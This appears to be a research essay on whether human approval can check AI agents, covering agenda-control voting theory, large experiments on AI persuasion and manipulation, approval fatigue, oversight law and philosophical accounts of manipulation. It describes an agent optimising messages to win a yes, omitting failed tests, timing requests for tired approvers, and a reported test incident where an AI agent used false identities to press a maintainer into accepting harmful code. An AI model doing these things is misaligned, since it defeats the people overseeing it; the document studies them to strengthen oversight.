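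Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, summarise McKelvey's theorem on policies with at least two dimensions, such as a tax rate and a school budget. Unless some policy is unbeaten, which is very unlikely, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. The agenda-setter must know everyone's preferences, and voters must choose the option they prefer in each vote rather than vote strategically. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. He noted that the votes can reach "even Pareto dominated points", which are outcomes that every voter likes less than some other available outcome.

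In a small example, voters A, B and C divide 100 units among themselves, and each wants as large a share as possible. D sets the agenda but has no vote and starts with nothing.

| Division | A | B | C | D | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 49 | 0 | 1 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 0 | 50 | 1 | 49 | B and C |
| Third proposal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 | A and C |

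Each proposal passes two to one against the division before it. Every voter knows what is on offer and votes for the division that gives them more, yet all three would prefer the original division to the last one. D succeeds because a voter left with nothing will support the next proposal in return for one unit. The first vote leaves C in that position, and the second leaves A there. The voters' combined holdings fall from 100 to 99, then to 51, then to 3.

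This method requires a group. A committee that compares each revised plan only with the previous version can end up with a plan it likes less than the one it started with. This cannot happen to a single approver who has consistent preferences and always chooses the better of two plans.

### Rules that limit the agenda-setter

Feld and colleagues argue that agenda-setters usually have much less control over the outcome than McKelvey's theorem suggests. They treat two issues as the axes of a map on which each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, the policy at that point beats every other. The lines rarely all meet, but the smallest circle that touches all of them, called the yolk, marks the centre of opinion.

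One vote can move a policy outwards by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1 and the current policy is 2 from the centre, the agenda-setter needs at least nine votes to reach a policy 20 from the centre. Reaching it in nine would require increasingly wide swings across the map. Limiting how far each proposal can move the policy makes this harder. With a limit of 6, a single vote starting 10 from the centre can move the policy only about 0.6 further out.

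Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, so large groups should be fairly safe from extreme outcomes on questions like these. A, B and C have little such protection, because there are only three of them and each wants a larger share. Disputes of that kind have no central outcome that votes tend to return to.

Voters can also protect themselves by looking ahead. If D has to announce all three proposals in advance, B can see that accepting 50 in the second vote will leave him with 0 after the third. He therefore votes to keep his 49, and A votes to keep her 50. The third proposal then fails too, because A and B prefer what they have. The final division is 50, 49 and 0, with 1 for D.

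Feld and colleagues report that Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast established the general limit in 1984. If the agenda is fixed and voters look ahead, then, ties aside, the final outcome must beat either the original division or a proposal that beats the original division. The outcome therefore cannot be one that all three voters like less than the original, because the voters who would support a proposal over the original would also support it over that outcome.

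But D can still do well by choosing a better agenda. Suppose D announces two successive proposals. The first gives A 1, B 35 and C 0, leaving 64 for D. The second gives A 0 and B and C 34 each, leaving 32. If the voters reject the first proposal, B and C will pass the second, since each gets one unit more than in the original division, and A will get nothing. A and B therefore vote for the first proposal, which then beats the second, and D gets 64. A knowingly gives up 33 units because she would otherwise lose all 34.

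It matters whether the agenda is fixed before voting begins. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) study an agenda-setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. They find that, given enough rounds, she gets her favourite outcome even from voters who look ahead, provided that for every other outcome there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer to it. When she can transfer money between people, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule.

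The division example shows why. With one vote left, D would offer B and C 34 each and keep 32. With two votes left, the voters know that a no vote leads to that division, so A and B will accept a proposal that leads to 1 for A, 35 for B and 64 for D. With three votes left, they know that a no vote leads to this second division, so A and C accept a proposal that leads to 2 for A, 1 for C and 97 for D. The voters lose nearly everything even though they foresee how each later vote will go.

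This result requires a known final round, and it does not hold if any one voter has a veto. Ali and colleagues note that an agenda-setter has much less power if the group can always reconsider, so she has a reason to invent deadlines. She also gains from bringing in money or unrelated issues, because they help her find something that a majority will accept at each step. This is another reason to restrict which questions can be combined.

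A final vote between the winning proposal and the original status quo gives stronger protection. According to Feld and colleagues, British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo last. D could then get at most 32 units, by offering B and C 34 each. If the final vote had to be unanimous, D would get nothing, because D can gain only if at least one voter loses.

| Rule | Most that D can get |
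|---|---|
| Voters consider only the current vote | 97 |
| Fixed agenda, voters look ahead | 64 |
| D adapts each of three proposals, voters look ahead | 97 |
| Final majority vote against the original division | 32 |
| Final unanimous vote against the original division | 0 |

The last proposal has to be compared with the original division, because comparing it with the proposal before it would only repeat the vote that D has already won. This comparison also doesn't help when the status quo is bad. In Romer and Rosenthal's referendum, the budget of 80 passes because the alternative is 20.

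The right to amend solves that problem. Any voter could propose 50, which beats both 20 and 80. In the division example, amendments would let voters take back D's share, but they might never settle how to divide it, since two of them can always gain at the third's expense. For policies with several issues, *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers voting on one issue at a time. This can stop the cycling, because each issue then has its own median. An approver who can edit an AI agent's plan has a similar advantage over one who can only accept or reject it, if she knows enough to think of a better one.

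## How strongly AI systems persuade, and how carefully people approve

An approver who can edit a plan, or who insists on comparing it with the status quo, still has to judge what she is reading. Economic and voting models give the most a persuader can achieve under stated assumptions. They cannot establish the ceiling in premise 4, which is how often real people approve a harmful plan when an AI system argues for it as persuasively as it can. Experiments with more than 100,000 people come closer to doing so, but almost all of them measured political opinions, so they are better evidence of how persuasive AI systems are than of how people respond to requests for permission.

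### The effect of one conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British adults talked by text with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. People who talked with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o rated their agreement nearly 12 points higher than a control group did.

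A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 raised agreement by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model raised it by 3.6 points more than the message did. An approver who questions an agent about its plan learns more, but she also gives the agent a chance to persuade her by answering her doubts one by one.

How much a chatbot persuades people depends heavily on the topic. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar conversations about candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The samples were more than 5,800 people for the candidates and 500 for the measure (Argyle 2025, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*). In the American presidential race, a conversation raised support for the candidate the chatbot argued for by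 only 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is still more than the average political advertisement achieves (Vargiu and Nai 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). On the Massachusetts measure, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

A likely reason is that most Americans had held a view of Donald Trump for years, while few had thought much about the law on psychedelics. When an agent asks someone to approve an unfamiliar plan, that person is probably more like the voters in Massachusetts.

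A rise in average agreement doesn't show how many people would change a yes-or-no answer. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, counted how many of their 19,145 participants supported a policy. They used two American proposals, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In their first experiment, chatbots raised the share in favour of the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted no more than a minute, so the comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' advantage.

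In the second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of participants holding the position it argued for by 19 percentage points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. Anthropic's models also ranked first in the earlier experiment, but the margins of error on these pooled figures overlap. All four models are now about a year old.

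Even the weakest of these results would change the agent's choice in the example of three plans. Suppose that, for any plan, the agent can persuade 12% of the people who would otherwise refuse it.

| Plan | Worth to the agent | Chance of a yes, neutral description | Chance of a yes after persuasion | Expected value after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (safe) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| D (doubtful) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
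| H (harmful) | 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 1.64 |

The agent now proposes H, even though it fails to persuade almost nine in ten of the people who would have refused. But nobody has shown that chatbots can change people's decisions about plans as often as they change political opinions.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Approvers have always dealt with salespeople, lobbyists and colleagues who want a yes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems are harder to resist than human persuaders. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Most of the conversations were about ten British policy questions.

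For the human side, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find the most persuasive members of the public, and recruited 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. To help the debaters, the researchers let them choose the policy questions, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points out of 100 |
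|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

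The AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters once the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. Without these limits, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of material rather than from special insight into people. This is fairly good news for permission requests that consist of a command and one line of explanation, but less reassuring for long plans or for an agent that answers every question at length.

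Among participants who initially opposed the assigned stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Premise 4 is therefore only partly true, at least for political opinions, since the AI failed to win over about half of the opponents it talked to.

A further experiment tested whether people would also give away a small amount of real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control group, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

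### More facts, not always true ones

Premise 3 is that the agent chooses its influence to get a yes. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues built systems that did nearly this. They trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models' effect of 7.3 points, and it made a small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points, and that information about the individual user adds less than half a point. People can therefore build a persuasive agent without access to the largest models.

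Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. The effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. But the models also became less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78% with other instructions. The researchers estimate that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 16 points on average, and those who disagreed at first by 26. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across all the conditions they tested.

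The false claims may be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. It is also unclear how widely the factual approach helps. When Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction, it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 but cut GPT-5's persuasive effect almost in half, from 20 percentage points to 11.

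People were very poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were actually inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). So an approver cannot rely on her own suspicion to decide which of an agent's claims to check, and the limit p/t doesn't protect her if she accepts false claims without checking them.

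Another possible defence is to screen an agent's messages for manipulative tactics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how often such tactics appear and whether they work. They had Gemini 3 Pro try to sway people's choices about public policy, investments and food supplements. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The researchers gave two versions of the model the same hidden goal, but told one to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt and false promises, and the other not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

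In the policy conversations, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's. Yet both versions were about equally successful, and both did better than the cards. The manipulative instructions helped in some other comparisons. For example, they led more people to reverse their choice of supplement. In the investment task, they strengthened views people already held but did not reverse significantly more of them.

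Participants were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used some tactics mainly on people who were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues counted every change of mind as a success, whether honest argument or manipulation had caused it. Still, an approver who sees no manipulative phrases in a request has little reason to conclude that it hasn't steered her.

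### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

A quiz can measure how much harder it is to persuade people of a wrong answer than of a right one because, unlike experiments on political opinions, it uses questions with agreed right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose their assigned answer. The quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful.

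| Persuader | People who chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | People who chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | Wrong choices per right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 0.42 |
| Paid human | 78% | 38% | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 45% | 0.54 |

The first row gives the results for people who worked alone. Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and misled them more when it argued for the wrong one. The quiz takers could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but Claude narrowed the gap. In terms of the three plans, an agent facing these people would do better to argue for the wrong answer if it valued that answer more than about 1.8 times as much as the right one. If it couldn't influence them, the threshold would be about 2.4 times.

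These approvers were unusually easy to mislead because the questions were hard and they were not allowed to search the web. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than humans overall, but it was better at getting people to choose wrong answers.

The quiz also offers some evidence that people learn. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, though the decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues looked at participants who had remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. These participants followed Claude 73% of the time before that and 61% of the time afterwards. Participants who stayed that sure while a human argued for a wrong answer went on trusting their partner about as much as before.

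An approver who works with an agent every day has many more chances than the quiz takers did to catch it misleading her. But the quiz takers saw a wrong argument on about half of the questions, which gave them a warning. An agent that described a hundred routine plans honestly and misrepresented only the next one would give her no such warning, and its good record might make her less careful.

### How long the effect lasts

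Much of the effect disappears within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained. In the American election experiment, about a third remained. In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the 2026 study's participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too little to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to Claude about Save the Children were no more generous than the control group when they received another £1 about four and a half months later.

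The wearing off of persuasion helps an approver only if she can still change her mind. If she has given an agent continuing access to a database, she may later think about it more coolly and withdraw the permission, but if she has let the agent delete the database, her doubts come too late. None of the experiments measured how much persuasion wears off overnight or within a week, which are the periods that matter most in practice.

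### From an opinion to a permission

Moving a survey slider from 40 to 52 shows a change of opinion, but it does not authorise anything. The participants in these experiments were mostly online volunteers who received a small payment and talked for a few minutes before giving their opinion. They had no professional duty to check the claims and would suffer no consequences if they were wrong. A manager who could lose her job over a harmful plan has better reasons to look for flaws, and often has colleagues and records to consult.

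Other differences make the approver's position weaker. Voters hear about an issue from many sources, but an approver may know almost nothing about a plan except what the agent has told her. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). An approver may instead take an agent's summary for a neutral report. She may also have worked with the same agent for months, whereas the experiments paired strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations and higher stakes among the questions for future research.

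None of these experiments tested whether people would approve a specific plan from an agent that stood to gain from it. The results make it plausible that such an agent could raise its chances of approval by ten percentage points or more, but they don't show how large the increase could be for any particular approver.

In one real case, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an AI agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The code needed the maintainer's approval, and the maintainer refused. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran the test, urges caution in interpreting the incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that unsanctioned actions occurred in only 10 of 122 test runs, under conditions unlike those of public use. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off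 some of the developers' safeguards. It cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. It has found no evidence that real-world harm resulted.

The maintainer was in several ways a better approver than the people in the experiments. The maintainer's role included checking contributions, the code was open to inspection, and rejecting a contribution left the project as it was. But AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

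### Approval without scrutiny

An agent doesn't need to persuade an approver who isn't paying attention. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Approval fatigue sets in when someone has answered so many requests that she stops checking them closely. Either can lead an approver to say yes to a harmful plan that the agent has described honestly.

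Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build agents makes both problems worse. The person who checks an agent's work is usually the one who wants it finished. She has to follow plans, commands and intermediate results that the agent produces faster than she can read. She also tends to see the agent's proposal before forming her own view, which makes her more likely to agree with it.

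Practice may not help, because a reliable system gives people little to practise on. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which the more a system can do by itself, the less its operators keep up the skills and knowledge they need when it goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues review early evidence that the same is happening with AI, but their position paper doesn't measure how many harmful actions people miss.

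The example of the three plans shows that even a little inattention can matter. Suppose the agent describes every plan neutrally. The approver reads a share r of the requests, chosen unpredictably, judges those as well as before, and approves the rest unread. H's chance of approval is then (1 − r) + 0.05r, because she approves every unread request for H and one in twenty of those she reads. S's chance is (1 − r) + 0.95r.

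| Requests the approver reads | Chance that H passes | H's expected value | S's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 24% | 2.40 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 53% | 5.25 | 0.98 |

If the approver skips reading one request in twenty, the agent does better with H than with S, even though nobody has deceived her and she is still a good judge of everything she reads. If the agent could predict when she would be tired or in a hurry, it could time its requests accordingly and do better still.

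Her habit of approving requests she hasn't read does more damage than her failure to read them. If she refused every unread request, H would pass with probability 0.05r and S with probability 0.95r. S would then be 19 times as likely to pass as H however few requests she read, and the agent would go on proposing S. But she would also hold up a lot of harmless work. She would notice those delays immediately and never see the harmful proposals her refusals had prevented, which helps explain why people drift towards approving.

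High approval rates alone do not prove this drift. Claude Code's users approve almost every request about a single action, but they may be reading each one and finding that nearly all are fine. To tell careful approvers from careless ones, a researcher would need to know how often they accept requests they should refuse.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, nearly all of whom used coding agents several times a week. The developers often began their oversight before the agent did anything, by setting limits on it and working out a plan with it. They then watched it work and reviewed the result. But they found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing the automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than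 perfect oversight.

Discussing these interviews, Mitchell and colleagues note that some developers also assumed an agent would follow its plan. This weakens the case for approving whole plans instead of single actions. Claude Code's users seem to examine plans more critically, but their scrutiny helps little if the agent later departs from the plan and nobody notices.

The interviews cannot show how common these shortcuts are. The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. This seems likely, because someone who cannot read code has little except the tests and the agent's own account by which to judge the work.

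### What oversight rules ask of people

Laws and official policies often rely on human overseers without evidence that they can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use, and by letting agencies and vendors blame its mistakes on the person who was supposed to catch them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

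His criticism puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an approval step makes a system safe. Human review can still work, as it did when the maintainer refused the harmful code.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than simply requiring that a person be present. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

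- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

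Article 14 identifies automation bias as a problem, which many oversight policies do not. But overseers can know about the bias and still fail to resist it, and the article sets no standard for how many errors they must catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list what overseers should be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. Green's approach would require a provider to test whether they can, for instance by slipping known errors into the overseers' work and counting how many they found.

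Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. Its requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force that July and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

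## What separates manipulation from honest persuasion

An overseer who understands a system, watches for automation bias and is free to refuse can still say yes because an agent has manipulated her. One remedy would be to count only answers given without manipulation, a rule like one medicine already uses. Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026). But they agree much less about which influences are manipulative.

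If someone could recognise manipulation reliably, a rule that invalidates manipulated approval would greatly weaken premise 4, because an agent that manipulated people into approving a harmful plan would still not be authorised to carry it out. The definition of manipulation must be broad enough to stop harmful plans from passing, but not so broad that nobody can validly approve anything a persuasive agent proposes.

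### Six ways to change a mind

Suppose an agent wants a manager to let it move her company's records to a new system. It could use any of these:

- A lie. It says it has tested the backups, although it hasn't.
- Selected facts. It lists nine tests that the new system passed and leaves out the one it failed, because she would refuse if she knew.
- A vivid true story. It describes in painful detail a firm that went bankrupt when its old system broke down.
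- Flattery. It tells her that she is braver than other managers, which it has no reason to believe.
- A sound argument. It makes a complete and correct case for the move, but only because it predicts that this will work on her. It would have used a horoscope if a horoscope worked better.

The sixth case adapts an example from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to help him survive, and the AI deliberately converts him to a religion because belonging to a church would give him a support group. The AI's overseer may regard this as education, or wrongly assume that the user sees it that way. In the adapted case, the AI honestly advises a lonely user to join a church choir for the company. A year later he shares the congregation's faith and wants different things from life, though nobody planned this.

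### Getting around reason

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the philosopher Moti Gorin describes what he takes to be the dominant view, that manipulation necessarily bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. These include the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's own values, and act on the result.

Few influences bypass reason entirely. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would if they worked as well as people imagine. But even a liar relies on the other person's reasoning, since the manager has to infer from the supposedly tested backups that the move is safe. The word "subvert" covers more cases. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to turn down a treatment that he considers futile. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she declines. He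 has exploited an existing flaw in her reasoning without clouding her mind.

Gorin's best counterexample involves no flaw in the target's reasoning. Jacques believes that his life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the strongest arguments for atheism, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, which he does. James tells no lies, and Jacques reasons as calmly and clearly as ever. If James has manipulated Jacques, then someone can manipulate a person using only good arguments.

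A defender of the view could reply that reason is supposed to lead people to what they really ought to do, and that it didn't do so in Jacques's case. But then nobody could tell whether an influence was manipulative without first knowing the right decision. That would make the definition useless for approval, since the approver's job is to work out the right decision.

The view also has trouble with influences that don't appeal to reason but seem harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions dressing up for a job interview, which gives the employer very little information about what the applicant is usually like.

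### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Noggle judges this by the manipulator's own standards, so an agent that passes on a falsehood it believes is mistaken rather than manipulative. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the agent's sincerity would make no difference. Noggle's standard is hard to apply to an AI system because someone would have to establish what the system "thinks" is false or excessive.

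Nagging is a counterexample to both versions. A parent who finally buys the phone after the twentieth request may not have acquired a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Emotional blackmail and peer pressure can work the same way.

Those tactics fit better with the idea that manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than rational persuasion but weaker than coercion. In a 1986 example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it, but she agrees because refusing would be awkward. An agent that resubmits a rejected plan until the approver gives in is also applying pressure. But a lie can manipulate someone without any pressure, so most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

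Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover more cases, but it wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by causing a mistake. Trickery causes a faulty state of mind, and pressure causes people to act against their better judgement. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because the parent who gives in may have reasonably decided that some peace is worth a phone.

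### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) applies this to online manipulation, which they define as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The definition fits the agent that leaves out a failed test, because the manager cannot see what is missing.

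Yet some manipulation is done openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows the case of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she can see what he is doing. Klenk adds the case of a marketing expert who notices more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they are there and how they work, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

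Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on the victim. Under it, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated him if the buyer sees through the appeal, even though the salesman would have treated a less alert customer the same way. Klenk worries that governments would then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators. Rules that ask overseers to remain aware of their own biases already tend toward educating people.

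Whether an omission is hidden depends partly on what the other person expects. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob of her view on abortion. She sincerely believes it and has good arguments for it, but she withholds some true facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would wrongly count them against her view. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and argues that it is usually wrong, because Bob never agreed to let her choose his evidence.

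Anna's omission would not be rational manipulation if she had run out of time, or if Bob had a compelling reason to expect it. People know that salespeople leave things out, and courts tell jurors that the rules exclude some kinds of evidence. So the same permission request could be manipulative if the approver thinks it is a neutral report, but not if she knows it is a sales pitch.

Labelling every request as a pitch would therefore make an agent's omissions less manipulative in Breakey's sense, but the approver would still not have the omitted facts. A persuader who is completely open about the method still has considerable power. The prosecutor had such power over the judge, even though the judge knew exactly how the prosecutor had designed the investigation.

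### Indifference to good reasons

Under Klenk's definition, someone acts manipulatively if and only if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. Klenk originally called this "careless" influence, but changed the word to "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because manipulators often plan extremely carefully.

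Under this definition, a politician who argues soundly only because sound arguments win votes is a manipulator. So is a video recommendation system that selects whatever keeps people watching. Klenk doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. Influence is manipulative if its function is to affect people, rather than doing so by accident, and the method wasn't chosen in order to show them reasons.

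The definition is very close to premise 3, that the agent chooses its influence to get a yes. By this definition, an agent that chose its words only to get a yes would be manipulating the approver every time it spoke to her, even when it told her the whole truth. Hackenburg and colleagues built a nearly literal example, a system that sent whichever draft reply was most likely to persuade. Discarding every answer such an agent got would be safe, but it would also discard a well-informed yes to an excellent plan.

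Klenk recognises that his definition may cover too much, including a great deal of what generative AI does. It also covers parents who distract a small child instead of explaining. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But then we can't decide whether someone's answer should count just by finding that an agent manipulated her. The definition can also cover too little. Anna carefully shows Bob the reasons for her view and hides only the facts that might lead him away from it. She isn't indifferent to reasons, so by Klenk's test she doesn't seem to be manipulating him.

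### The six cases compared

The table shows how each account would treat the six cases.

| Case | Bypasses or subverts reason | Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selected facts | Disputed | If the agent thinks they mislead | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vivid true story | Disputed | If the agent thinks it exaggerates the risk | No | No | If chosen only for its effect |
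| Flattery | Yes | Yes | No | Unless she sees through it | Yes |
| Sound argument | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unplanned change of values | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these answers are open to argument. The case of the selected facts is disputed because the manager reasons correctly from the facts she has but doesn't reach the conclusion she should. The answers for the sound argument would change under a variant of the hidden-influence account in which the manipulator conceals an intention, not the influence itself, because the manager can see the argument but can't see that the agent would have used a horoscope instead.

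This makes the sound argument a hard case for any rule. An honest adviser could have sent her exactly the same message. Only someone who knew how the agent selects its messages could tell the agent from the adviser, and an approver normally sees only the message. But she has received a correct and complete case for the plan, so it is hard to see what she has lost by approving it. The danger is that a sound argument may not be what works best for the next request.

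The choir member's conversion isn't manipulation under any of the accounts, because the AI never aimed at it. It can be manipulation in Dai's original version, where the AI means to convert the user. That is hidden influence if the AI conceals what it is doing, and indifference if it uses whatever will convert him instead of showing him reasons to believe. It is trickery only if the AI thinks the religion is false. But even the unplanned conversion makes the user's approval hard to rely on, because his later answers will come from his new values. If someone asks him whether he minds having changed, he will probably say no. Mathematical definitions are meant to handle such cases by comparing him with what he would have been without the AI's influence.

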